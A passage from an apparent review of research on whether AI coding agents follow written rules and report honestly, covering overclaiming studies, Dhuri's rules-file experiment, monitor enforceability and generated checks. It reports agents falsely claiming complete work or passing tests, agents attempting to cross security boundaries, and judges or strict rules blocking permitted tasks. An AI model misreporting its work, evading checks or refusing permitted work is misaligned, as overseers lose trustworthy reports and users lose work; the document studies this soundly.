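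In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents given a set of files to review left at least one entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these runs ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it classifies overstate what the work accomplished. In one case, an agent had to add the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) to newly created, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but for some tables the code stopped before adding the indexes.

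Agents often have some basis for such claims. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) covers 184 failures in which the agent claimed success after its last test run passed. In 93 of them, the agent had run the project's own test suite, as most developers would, and the suite didn't catch the fault. The agent had less excuse in another group of at least 43 out of 300 failures, where its own test output had already named a test that the grader later failed.

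Agents' admissions that they fell short are more reliable than their claims of success, at least in the small sample of *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built other agents. Nine of the builders' reports conflicted with the record, and in all nine the builder had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which a builder admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. A developer can therefore act on an agent's statement that it skipped the tests, but should verify a claim that it ran them.

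Misleading reports are more common in some settings than in others. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small coding jobs with a tempting shortcut. Over 12 runs each, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst did so twice. These jobs were short, though, and an agent that has to read a long list of files has more opportunities to leave something out.

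### Dhuri's experiment

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a case in which the agent tested its work and the tests passed, but most of the work still failed. Dhuri, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the experiment in October 2026. Four agents extended small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control, with a three-step task for each application. Claude Code worked on 20 applications and the other three agents on about 12.

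The agents did each task with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. The rules were typical of a company that handles sensitive data, such as storing passwords only in scrambled form. Dhuri took all verdicts from records the agents couldn't change, including the results of hidden tests. Dhuri wrote these tests from the task descriptions before any run and stored them where the agents couldn't read them. The table shows the average percentage of hidden tests passed at the end of the task.

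| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Codex CLI | 99.0 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.9 |

Codex CLI's drop came from a clash between two rules. One required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. The other required an idempotency key, a unique label the client attaches to a request, for any operation a client might retry. If the same request arrives twice, the server recognises the label and acts only once, so a customer doesn't pay twice. The rule gave webhooks (automatic messages between systems) and payment calls as examples.

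Codex CLI applied the key rule even to operations where the task didn't mention a key, such as issuing access credentials. The hidden tests never sent a key for these operations, so its code failed them. The other three agents followed the task. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, while its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it meant included some it had written itself, and these did pass.

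Codex CLI may not have been dishonest, and Dhuri doesn't claim that it was. Its statement about its own tests was true. In all four applications concerned, it said openly after the first step that the new operation required a key, although it didn't say that this went beyond the task. Its reading is also defensible, since the rules file required agents to resolve ambiguity by choosing the strictest reading consistent with the task. Dhuri hadn't planned the clash and accepts that the hidden tests reflect only one of the reasonable interpretations.

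Codex CLI based its own tests on the same reading of the rules as its code, so the tests could catch a slip in carrying out that reading but not a mistake in the reading itself. Claude Code and Codex CLI, whose commands Dhuri could read from the trace, had run the tests before their closing message in all 288 steps, so skipping the tests wasn't the problem.

The "11 of 36" result reflects only four separate misreadings, because the 11 steps come from four applications and the later steps inherited the decision made in the first. These 11 were the only such cases among 209 claims of completion across all agents and conditions. Each agent did each task once per condition, so Codex CLI might read the rule differently on another attempt. The applications were tiny, with 5 to 12 hidden tests at the final step, and one wrong reading could fail most of them. Codex CLI also ran a different model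 from the one in the published plan. Dhuri alone wrote the rules, tasks and tests, and scored all the messages.

The study's main measure was how many bugs of certain kinds the rules file prevented, but no such bugs occurred. Checking programs flagged 31 places in the code, and Dhuri, without knowing which condition they came from, judged them all to be false alarms.

Dhuri also wanted to know whether the file would keep agents from crossing security boundaries, for example by using a forbidden web address or following a planted instruction. The experiment can't show this because of a script error. At three of the four boundaries, all runs with the rules file or no file had a gate, and only the runs with a neutral file had none. Agents tried to cross the gated boundaries in 5 of 90 runs, three without the file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. Even without the error, the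 published plan allowed no verdict from 15 runs per condition at each boundary.

### What self-review is good for

Self-review takes only one more prompt or session and needs no programming. Even in the weakest condition of Song's experiment, review caught more than a fifth of the planted errors, and a reviewer that ranks working code above faulty code 89% of the time does far better than chance. For a rule that no program yet covers, self-review may be the only check a small team has. Where a program can check the rule, there is some evidence that it improves on written rules alone. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system that turns instruction-file rules into programs, which reached 88.3% compliance, against 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt. That comparison doesn't show how much self-review would have improved compliance.

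Only a model or a person can judge whether an agent followed a semantic rule, but a model's judgment can be made easier to verify. Yang and colleagues required their model judge to support every answer with evidence from the record that a program could look up. They counted a run as non-compliant if the program could not find the cited evidence or the judge was uncertain. In the web shop, a fresh reviewer could similarly be required to quote the passage it considers an explanation. A program could then confirm that the passage exists and came before the first edit, and a person would only have to decide whether it explains anything.

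## Which rules a program can decide

Most written rules are easier for a program to check than the explanation rule. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, examined each statement in the instruction files of 64 popular open-source projects and recorded what a program would have to observe to enforce it. They favoured recent projects about AI agents, so the files for a web shop, for example, may differ somewhat. They were also arguing for their own tool, which enforces rules from inside the operating system.

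The 84 files contained 2,116 statements. Of these, 64% were policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest were descriptions, such as "The backend uses Express with TypeScript." Passages about the development process were 87% policy, while those about architecture were 23%, because they mostly describe the project's layout.

Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and human annotators then reviewed 100 of them and found the labels correct. Finding no errors in 100 statements is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%, and reviewers may be inclined to agree with a label they are shown.

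### Four tiers

Zheng and colleagues sorted the 1,361 policies into four tiers according to what a check has to examine.

| Tier | Share of policies | What a check has to examine | Rule from the web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic only | 17% | Reasoning, communication or style | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| Content | 38% | The contents of files | UI code must not import from the database layer |
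| Per-event | 29% | One command, file access or network connection | Use pnpm, not npm |
| Cross-event | 16% | The order of several events, or the path of data between them | Run the full test suite before committing |

The explanation rule and the test rule appear almost word for word among their published examples. The other two placements follow from their definitions. A single `npm install` breaks the pnpm rule, whereas checking the test rule requires tracking what happened before the commit.

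Cross-event policies are the smallest group, but 81% of the projects have at least one. They include rules about order, release checklists, and rules that link one change to another, such as "update docs when behavior changes". In 43% of the projects, the files contain policies from all four tiers, so a team that wants to check every policy needs more than one kind of check.

Zheng and colleagues call the 83% of policies outside the semantic tier "system-observable", but a program can't decide quite all of them. They wrote no checks for the content tier, which is the largest, and left it to linters. Linters routinely check one of their examples, "Prefer const over let", which concerns two ways of declaring a variable in JavaScript. But no linter can decide whether code follows "keep functions readable", which is also a rule about the contents of files.

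The boundary of the semantic tier is also unclear. Zheng and colleagues give "please write comments for each function" as an example of a semantic rule. A program can't tell whether a comment is useful, but it can easily find functions that have none. The 83% is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the share of rules that leave evidence a program could examine.

### Facts missing from the rule

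A program also needs the names of the files and commands a rule refers to, which the rule often omits. Of the 1,127 system-observable policies, only 26.4% include every command, path and pattern that a check needs. That is about 300 rules, or 22% of all the policies. "Never push to main directly" is one of them, and the pnpm rule would be another. Another 64.2% of the system-observable policies depend on facts about the project, and 9.4% on the current task.

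The meaning of "run the full test suite" depends on the project. In the web shop, `pnpm test` might run the 400 ordinary tests, with a separate command for slower tests that operate the shop in a browser. It's unclear from the rule whether "full" includes the browser tests. In a project written in Go, the command would be `go test ./...`. Somebody also has to decide whether a run counts if it failed or came before the latest edit. Zheng and colleagues take "run tests before committing" to mean that the tests ran after the most recent edit, and their sample rule also requires them to have passed. That reading is sensible, but neither condition is in the original wording.

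Cross-event policies are already the hardest to write checks for, and they are also the most likely to depend on missing facts: 95% need context from the project or the task, compared with 58% of content policies.

Whether an update breaks the rule "Do not update dependencies without approval" depends on the task, because the user may have approved it earlier in the session. A program can find a message in which the user wrote "sure, go ahead", but it can't reliably determine what the user approved. If the harness asks for approval with a button and records the click next to the proposed update, a program can easily check the rule.

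Zheng and colleagues conclude that fixed rules can cover only the 26.4%, and that the agent should write the concrete rules itself because it reads the project anyway. This seems too pessimistic for a team that writes checks for its own project, because the team knows its test command and can put it in a check that works until the command changes. By the same figures, 90.6% of the system-observable policies need nothing that varies from task to task. An agent that writes its own check can also repeat its own misreading, as Codex CLI did with its tests in Dhuri's experiment.

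A program can't decide whether an agent followed a rule, even a precise one, if the evidence is missing. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an analysis of recorded attacks on agents, concludes that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. Even the pnpm rule has this problem, because an agent can call npm from inside a script, and the trace may not record that call.

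### Prohibitions and obligations

The tiers describe what information a check needs. Whether a rule forbids or requires something determines when the check can give a result.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave this difference a precise form. They treat a run of a program as a sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens. ("Safety" is a technical term here and covers harmless matters like the choice of pnpm.) If a run σ violates a safety property *P*, the violation happens at an identifiable point, after which no continuation τ can repair it:

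$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{<i}\,\tau \notin P$$

where σ<sub><i</sub> is the first *i* steps of the run. Once the agent has run `npm install`, nothing it does later will change that.

A liveness property stipulates that some "good thing" eventually happens. Here, every partial run α still has some continuation β that satisfies the property:

$$\forall \alpha \;\, \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P$$

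Suppose an agent has changed how the web shop calculates postage but hasn't updated the documentation. It can still do so at any later step, so a program has no grounds to report a violation while the run continues.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property, and ordinary rules often mix the two. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that helps security analysts. The safety requirement is that an incident ticket must exist at every step, and the liveness requirement is that the agent must resolve or escalate the ticket before finishing.

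A rule worded as an obligation can really be a prohibition. "Run the full test suite before committing" only forbids committing without first running the suite, so an agent that never commits can't break it. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. An idle agent would therefore get a perfect score on an instruction file made up entirely of prohibitions.

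### What a gate can't enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. It proves that two requirements together limit these monitors to enforcing safety properties. A monitor must stop an unacceptable partial run even if a later step would put things right, because the program might halt before taking that step. It must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps.

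In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't guarantee that the customer gets the service, because the seller can simply stop.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) derives a similar limit for gates on agents' tool calls. Suppose a rule requires agents to eventually confirm every payment they make. If the gate allows a payment, the agent may never confirm it, and nobody can take the payment back. If the gate refuses, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. A system that held the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but Ray's gates have to decide before the next step.

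A gate also can't enforce some safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing logins. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because it can't stop time from passing. It can only detect the violation when the deadline passes. An after-the-fact check tests both rules in the same way, by comparing the times in the record.

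A program can't decide some other rules even afterward. Zheng and colleagues list the cross-event policy "Data read from .env must not reach the network", where `.env` is a file that usually contains passwords and keys. Schneider points out that whether information has flowed from one place to another depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs. A check of a single trace can find a literal copy of a password in an outgoing message, but it can't rule out that the agent sent the password in a disguised form.

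In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule. ActPlane, for instance, can block network connections from any process that has read the file. This also stops a process that read only a harmless setting from the file and then tried to download a package.

### When an obligation falls due

Alpern and Schneider treat every run as infinite, with a program that halts repeating its last state forever. An agent's session ends, and by then the agent has either updated the documentation or not.

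Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a checker called ContrAgent that makes use of this. It can apply the same rule as a gate during the session or to a finished trace. A rule that every refund needs a confirmation has the form

$$G(\text{refund} \rightarrow F\,\text{confirmation})$$

where *G* means "always" and *F* means "eventually". After a refund, the rule remains pending for as long as the session lasts. If the session ends without a confirmation, the verdict becomes a failure. For a prohibition, the live check and the check of the finished trace agree about whether the agent broke it (provided the rule's assumptions about the environment held). For an open-ended obligation, only the end of the session can settle the matter. So an after-the-fact check can decide rules that no gate can enforce.

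Somebody still has to define what counts as the end. In the web shop, one session might change the postage calculation on Monday and another might update the documentation on Tuesday. A check at the end of Monday's session would report a violation, though the team wouldn't consider it one. A check when the team merges the work into the main version would avoid this, but the warning would come later. Neither check can fully decide whether "behaviour" changed, because a programmer can rewrite a function without changing what it does. A simple program can report only that code in certain folders changed and the documentation didn't.

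A deadline can turn an obligation into a prohibition. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, the liveness property "nobody waits forever" becomes a safety property when changed to "nobody waits longer than a fixed limit". For the documentation rule, the team could forbid any commit that changes the postage code without also changing its documentation. A gate could then enforce this at each commit.

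The new rule is stricter, though. It blocks an agent that puts the code in one commit and the documentation in the next, which the original rule allows. Schneider warns that a stricter policy can forbid harmless runs, and that in the extreme case it forbids everything.

Nikolaou and colleagues check obligations before the run instead. Their agent has to write its entire plan as a small program before it calls any tool. A model checker, a program that explores every path through such a plan, can look for a path on which the ticket stays open. The method needs all the possible steps in advance, so it can't check an agent that chooses each step after reading the last result. It also simplifies loops, so it may reject some acceptable plans.

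Zheng and colleagues don't count prohibitions and obligations separately, but obligations appear to be common in their data. They had a model translate the 607 per-event and cross-event policies into formal rules, and 66% of the resulting clauses only notify the agent, an effect intended for rules that tell it to do something. Later edits may shift the balance toward prohibitions. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 78% of developers said they change rules to correct the AI's errors, and they typically do so by adding a new prohibition.

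### Substitutes for a semantic rule

For a semantic rule, a team can choose a measurable proxy, a model judge or a human reader.

A proxy for the explanation rule might require the agent to write at least 30 words before its first edit. This check is easy to run and gives the same result every time, but it measures only length. It passes 30 words of filler and fails "The total is wrong because postage is added twice", which is a good explanation. An agent that knows the threshold can also meet it without explaining anything. The team could raise the minimum to miss fewer violations or lower it to get fewer false alarms, but no word count will separate explanations from other text.

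Proxies do better where bad behaviour shows up in the tool calls. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 recorded agent sessions, 301 of them unsafe. Its fixed rules caught 87% of the unsafe sessions, and 97% of the sessions they flagged were unsafe. The sessions they missed were unsafe because of their meaning, which a check of the calls couldn't detect. The team derived the rules from the benchmark's own list of risk types, so the rules would probably catch less on risks that aren't listed. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

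A model judge can consider what the text means, but its verdicts are fallible, and the team has to choose which errors it would rather accept. Ray describes a judge that scores each action and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold misses fewer violations but flags more acceptable actions. Any fixed body of information allows a best possible trade-off between the two errors, and Ray shows that no combination of judges working from that information can beat it. A real judge may fall well short of this limit, so a better model or a panel of judges can still help. Going beyond the limit requires more information, such as the trace as well as the closing message.

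Using a model judge for rules that a program could decide can keep agents from completing permitted tasks. Xiao and colleagues ran customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. When a second model judged each call against the written procedure, the system correctly blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, but agents completed only 24% of the permitted ones. With ContrAgent's fixed rules, the system also blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, and agents completed 90% of the permitted ones. Newer judges may obstruct fewer permitted tasks, and the experiment doesn't show how well a judge handles semantic rules.

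A person can interpret a rule according to its purpose, which neither a proxy nor a threshold can do. But at five minutes per session, reading the web shop's 200 sessions would take almost 17 hours. Reading 20 would show roughly how often agents break the rule but would miss most of the individual violations. People also make mistakes. On R-Judge, the human baseline was about 89% on a score that combines precision and recall, slightly below ContrAgent's 92%.

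Often only part of a rule needs a judge or a person. In Ray's example, an assistant must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can compare each recipient with the list, so only emails to other addresses require a judgment about their contents. For the documentation rule, a program can find the changes that altered the postage code but not the documentation, and a person then only has to decide whether those changes affected what the shop does.

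## Turning a written rule into a check

A developer can write some checks in a few minutes. ESLint, a widely used linter for JavaScript, can ban imports from chosen folders, so the web shop's import rule needs only a short entry in ESLint's settings:

```js
{
  files: ["src/ui/**"],
  rules: {
    "no-restricted-imports": ["error", { patterns: ["**/database/**"] }]
  }
}
```

To write this entry, the developer has to decide which folders count as "UI code" and "the database layer". The entry bans only direct imports. If a page imports a helper from another folder, and the helper imports from the database layer, ESLint reports nothing, although the team may have wanted to forbid that too.

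A file with 20 rules requires many such decisions, and somebody has to revisit them whenever the file changes. Researchers have therefore built systems in which a language model writes the checks in advance. Most of these checks are ordinary programs that run without the model.

### From sentence to program

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system of this kind for instruction files. The system first splits the file at its headings, because a rule's scope often depends on them. If "Use pytest" (a Python testing tool) appears under "Backend" and then "Testing", it applies only to the backend's tests. A model then rewrites the rule and its headings as one sentence that makes sense alone: "For backend testing, use the pytest framework for all unit and integration tests." This rewrite already interprets the rule, since the original didn't mention unit or integration tests.

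Finding the rules takes more work when they are spread over a project's documentation. For their benchmark of contribution policies, Truong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read the contributor documentation of 12 projects, from which it extracted 1,759 rules. Of these, 989 concerned something that a coding session leaves evidence of, and 823 of the 989 were mandatory. Projects often put instructions in comments in their contribution templates that browsers don't display, and a model that reads only the displayed page can end up with the opposite of the rule.

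Next, ContextCov uses a model to assign each rule to one of four types, each with its own generator. The last column of the table gives the number of checks of each type in Sharma's evaluation.

| Type | What the check examines | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | A command before it runs | Use pnpm, not npm | 296 |
| Source | The structure of the code in a file | Prefer arrow functions | 241 |
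| Architecture, by program | A map of which files import which | UI code must not import from the database layer | 158 |
| Architecture, by meaning | The code and its purpose | Don't use another component's storage keys | 93 |

Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 then writes the check in Python. Its prompt contains the rewritten rule, the project's folder structure and the relevant files, which supply some of the facts that the rule leaves out. The prompt also includes instructions to test the check on samples and revise it if it seems to raise false alarms. ContextCov accepts the code if it is valid Python and completes a trial run. For the last type in the table, which accounts for 93 of the 788 checks, Claude Code writes instructions for a model judge instead of a program, so these checks are not mechanical. The judge can only issue warnings.

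ContextCov stores each check in a file, next to the original sentence and its rewritten version. A developer can read, edit or switch off the check before it takes effect. If the developer later changes one section of the instruction file, ContextCov regenerates only the checks for that section.

### The pnpm rule in use

For the web shop, the stored entry could look like this, slightly simplified:

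```json
{
  "domain": "PROCESS",
  "original_text": "Use pnpm, not npm.",
  "refined_text": "Use pnpm for all packages. Block npm, yarn and bun.",
  "enforcement_level": "block",
  "check_code": "def check(cmd, args, env): ..."
}
```

When an agent runs `npm install`, the shell searches a list of folders for a program called `npm` and starts the first one it finds. ContextCov puts its own folder at the front of that list, with a small stand-in program called `npm` inside. The stand-in runs the check. If the command would break a rule, the stand-in prints the rule and exits with an error without starting the real npm. The agent receives the message as ordinary command output and can run `pnpm add` instead. If the check allows the command, the stand-in passes it unchanged to the real program.

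This partly solves the problem of an agent calling npm from inside a script. Programs started by the agent normally inherit the same list of folders, so the stand-in catches the call even if the trace records only the script's name. It doesn't catch a call that gives npm's full location, such as `/usr/bin/npm install`. Sharma accepts gaps like this because ContextCov is meant to catch an agent's honest mistakes, not to stop an attacker.

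### Strict readings of loose wording

The stored entry also blocks yarn and bun, two other package managers that the web shop's rule doesn't mention. ContextCov deliberately takes the strict reading when the wording is ambiguous, so "Use pnpm" blocks all three alternatives in every folder.

This seems right for yarn and bun, because using either would defeat the purpose of the rule just as npm would. "In every folder" is more doubtful. The web shop might have an old documentation site in a subfolder that still depends on npm, and an agent asked to update the site could not install its packages.

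Sharma argues that such false alarms are less harmful than missed violations. A developer who sees a false alarm can reword the rule or add an exception, whereas missed violations accumulate without anyone noticing. This argument is good if a developer sees the refusal soon, but it is weaker if the agent works unattended overnight and either gives up or looks for a way around the block. Sharma also suggests that the agent could propose a correction to the instruction file. A person would have to approve the correction, because otherwise the agent could remove any rule that got in its way.

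A strict reading can create a rule that nobody wrote. One of Sharma's examples comes from the instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The file lists four subfolders of `workbench` and describes what each contains. The example check treats this list as complete and reports any file placed elsewhere in `workbench`. But the list is only a description, and the check would forbid code that, in Sharma's scenario, already exists in a fifth subfolder, `workbench/common`. More than a third of the statements that Zheng and colleagues found in instruction files were descriptions, so a generator has many opportunities to make this mistake.

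Truong and colleagues also had to choose how to interpret rules, but they labelled each check as exact or approximate. Only 294 of their 823 checks are exact, such as checking a limit on the length of a commit message's first line. The other 529 are approximate because the documentation leaves part of the rule open.

Django's rule, for example, is that commit messages use the past tense ("Added a filter"). No short program can identify the past tense in every English sentence, so the check accepts a message if its first word, or the first word after the issue number, ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms such as "made" and "wrote". On the 3,661 commits where the answer was clear, the check agreed with the researchers' reading in all but 14. Most other projects use the imperative ("Add a filter"). If a model followed that more common convention when writing the check, the check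 would reject every correct message and accept every wrong one.

### ContextCov's results

Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from 12 open-source projects, mostly written in Python. Each comes with tests that show whether the agent has fixed the bug. The agent was OpenCode with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with several newer models. It did every task in three ways:

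- with the instruction file in its prompt and no feedback,
- with feedback from a critic, Claude Opus 4.5, which compared the agent's changes with the file,
- with feedback from ContextCov's checks.

In the two versions with feedback, the agent had up to five rounds to correct its work.

| | Instruction file only | Model critic | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no reported violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
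| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

To find out how often the checks were right, Sharma ran them on the projects' existing code, where they reported 5,435 violations. Human annotators examined a random sample of 384 and judged 82.8% of them to be real. This is precision, so it doesn't show how many violations the checks missed. It also gives more weight to checks with more reports, so one accurate check with a thousand reports can hide several inaccurate ones with a few reports each. The process checks, the largest group, presumably contributed no reports, because they examine commands and not files.

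### Problems with the comparison

In the ContextCov runs, the checks that gave the agent feedback also graded the final result. The 88.3% is therefore how often the agent could satisfy the checks with up to five rounds of feedback from them. That is useful to know, because a team is unlikely to use checks its agent can't satisfy. But an agent that satisfies a check counts as compliant even if the check misrepresents the rule. Likewise, some of the 99 runs that failed without feedback may not have broken any rule.

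In the paper's only comparison that doesn't depend on the checks, Sharma had the model critic judge the final changes from all three versions. The critic found no fault with 30.1% of the ContextCov changes and 29.2% of those made with the instruction file alone, which is almost no difference. Sharma says this is because the critic flags different problems than the checks do, often matters of style. That may be true, and a model critic is a poor measure, but the paper has no independent evidence that the agent followed the rules better.

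The claim that the critic reduced compliance from 67.0% to 50.3% rests on a suspicious number. ContextCov's checks and the critic both rated 151 of the 300 results produced with the critic's feedback as clean, and both found an average of 1.01 violations. They disagree widely on the other two versions, so they are very unlikely to have matched on both figures by chance. One set of numbers was probably copied over the other.

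If the 50.3% is the critic's verdict, it isn't comparable with the other two percentages in its row. By the critic's standard, its feedback would have helped, raising the share of clean results from 29.2% to 50.3%, but we wouldn't know how those results did under the executable checks. Sharma has released the evaluation results, which may settle the question. Until somebody confirms the figure, it isn't evidence that feedback from a model does more harm than good.

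The instruction files were also unusual. Most of the bug reports are older than the practice of writing such files, so Sharma had a model generate one for each project. Every rule had to come from something already in the project, such as its documentation, automated builds or linter settings. A rule derived from linter settings is easy to turn back into a check because the linter already checks it. How faithfully generated scripts capture the vaguer rules in real instruction files is a separate question.

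The number of fixed bugs is the most trustworthy result, because SWE-bench's own tests determined which bugs counted as fixed. With ContextCov, the agent fixed 22 bugs that it hadn't fixed with the instruction file alone, and failed to fix 9 that it had (p = 0.031). The extra rounds of work probably don't explain the gain, since the agent also had extra rounds with the critic and fixed no more bugs than without feedback. But Sharma made three such comparisons, and a standard correction for this would require a p-value below 0.017. The gain also came entirely from two projects, Django and SymPy. For pylint, the project with the most checks (135), the number of fixed bugs fell from three out of six to none, though six bugs are far too few to show that the checks caused the drop. It is fairly safe to conclude that the checks didn't make the agent much worse at fixing bugs.

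### Rules from corrections

An instruction file contains only the rules that somebody thought to write down. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead gets rules from users' corrections, such as "You left debug files again." The system decides whether a correction should apply to future tasks, as "from now on, be more detailed" should but "be detailed this time" shouldn't. If so, it stores the correction as a rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and tries to compile a check for it.

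To measure whether this helps, Zhou and colleagues collected two months of one person's sessions with coding agents. They made 19 tasks from times when the user had corrected the agent, and removed the preference behind the correction from each task. Six models then did five versions of the tasks. The table shows how many of the 29 preferences the models met on average.

| What the agent received | Preferences met |
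|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria and checks | 70.1% |

Giving the agent only the relevant rules didn't help, but the full list had just 29 rules, so there was little to distract the agent. This fits McMillan's finding that the length of an instruction file made no detectable difference.

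Most of the remaining violations also happened after the agent had received the rule. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in their plan but finished without following it, and others that treated the preference as less important than the task. A check at the end can catch both mistakes, which a shorter list doesn't prevent.

Selection can also leave out a rule that the agent needs. In a separate test, TellOnce's selector found 93% of the applicable rules when 47 were stored, but only 80% when 497 were stored. In a larger experiment with simulated users, selection reduced violations by only one to five percentage points.

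The increase from 54.0% to 70.1% corresponds to about 28 more preferences met out of 174 (29 for each of six models). Two of the researchers prepared the grading criteria by hand, and TellOnce learned its rules from other sessions, so the grading is more independent than ContextCov's. But the preferences all came from one person. The last version also added more precise wording, an explicit scope and feedback during the work all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

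The result also does not show that mechanical checks in particular are effective. TellOnce writes a program for only three simple kinds of rule: a word limit, required fields in a structured reply, and a field that must have a fixed value. It uses a language model for all its other checks. TellOnce therefore uses the word "compiled" more loosely than ContextCov does.

The larger experiment used three simulated users and newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ClawArena benchmark, checks and repairs reduced the share of replies with a violation by 15 to 16 percentage points compared with giving the agents the same rules as text. On MemoryArena, the reduction was at most three points, because the agents already followed most of the rules. GPT-6 Luna wrote the checks, simulated the users and graded the results. It graded without access to the checks' verdicts, but it may have made the same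 mistake about a preference in all three roles.

TellOnce treats ambiguous rules very differently from ContextCov. When a rule's meaning is unclear, TellOnce neither shows the rule to the agent nor checks it. If the meaning is clear but no check passes validation, the agent receives the rule as text only. In a test with 31 rules, TellOnce correctly wrote no check for the 19 that couldn't be decided from the available evidence, but it produced fully validated checks for only 8 of the other 12. TellOnce is therefore more likely than ContextCov to leave a violation unreported, but less likely to block permitted work. A team would probably prefer ContextCov's approach for a rule against deleting customer records and TellOnce's for a rule about comment style.

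### Who should write the check

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much generated checks can vary. For the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the agent's own model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules that block forbidden actions, all in a single call. The researchers then audited the rules against the benchmark's reference solutions and corrected two definitions. One had wrongly treated swapping one New York airport for another as a change of destination.

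They also had a model compile the same policy again with the uncorrected definitions. They compared the rule sets by counting how many correct actions in the reference solutions each would block. They had also written 33 small tests by hand.

| Rule set | Correct actions blocked, older tasks | Correct actions blocked, newer tasks | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First compilation, before the audit | 4 of 55 | 0 of 49 | not reported |
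| Second compilation, before the audit | 14 of 55 | 10 of 49 | 28 of 33 |
| First compilation, after the audit | 1 of 55 | 0 of 49 | 32 of 33 |

The second compilation would have blocked a quarter of the correct actions in the older tasks, mainly because its version of the restrictions on the cheapest tickets was stricter. The difference between the two compilations was larger than the effect of the audit. Zhang and colleagues compiled the policy only once more, which is not enough to show how much compilations usually differ. The difference is still a good reason to test the first set of checks a model produces before deploying it.

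A person's reading of a rule can also be wrong. Before the audit, the researchers' own handwritten version of the rules passed 31 of the 33 tests and failed the two that the audit later changed. They had misjudged what the airline's policy allowed, and noticed only when they compared their rules with worked examples. Someone reading their own team's rule has an advantage the researchers lacked, because the team can decide what the rule is supposed to mean. The main drawback of relying on a person is the time it takes.

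Having a separate model write the checks saves most of that time. Claude Opus 5 wrote all 823 checks in Truong and colleagues' benchmark, and none of the four models being graded helped write them. The human reviewers' verdicts suggest that about one check in eight is faulty. At that rate, a file with 20 rules would produce two or three faulty checks. The model also needs information about what its check will run on. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6 to turn a customer-service policy into code, and the prompt includes a recorded result from each tool that looks up data, to show the format.

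If the agent's own model writes the check, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, the check may repeat the model's misreading of the rule. ContextCov doesn't rule this out completely. Claude wrote its code, but a version of GPT-5.2 rewrote and sorted the rules, and the agent that ContextCov checked also ran on GPT-5.2.

Weaker agents also write less reliable checks. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the models behind the agents to turn a project plan into a list of steps and prerequisites, then update the list when the client changed the plan. The models got almost all the original prerequisites right. But when the client dropped a prerequisite, the smallest model, Qwen3.6-35B, recorded the change correctly only 68% of the time.

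A check needs a test of its meaning as well as its syntax, no matter who writes it. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026), a paper on translating written procedures for agents, makes this point about any translation that relies on a model's reasoning. It proposes dividing the procedure into parts and validating each one against the original.

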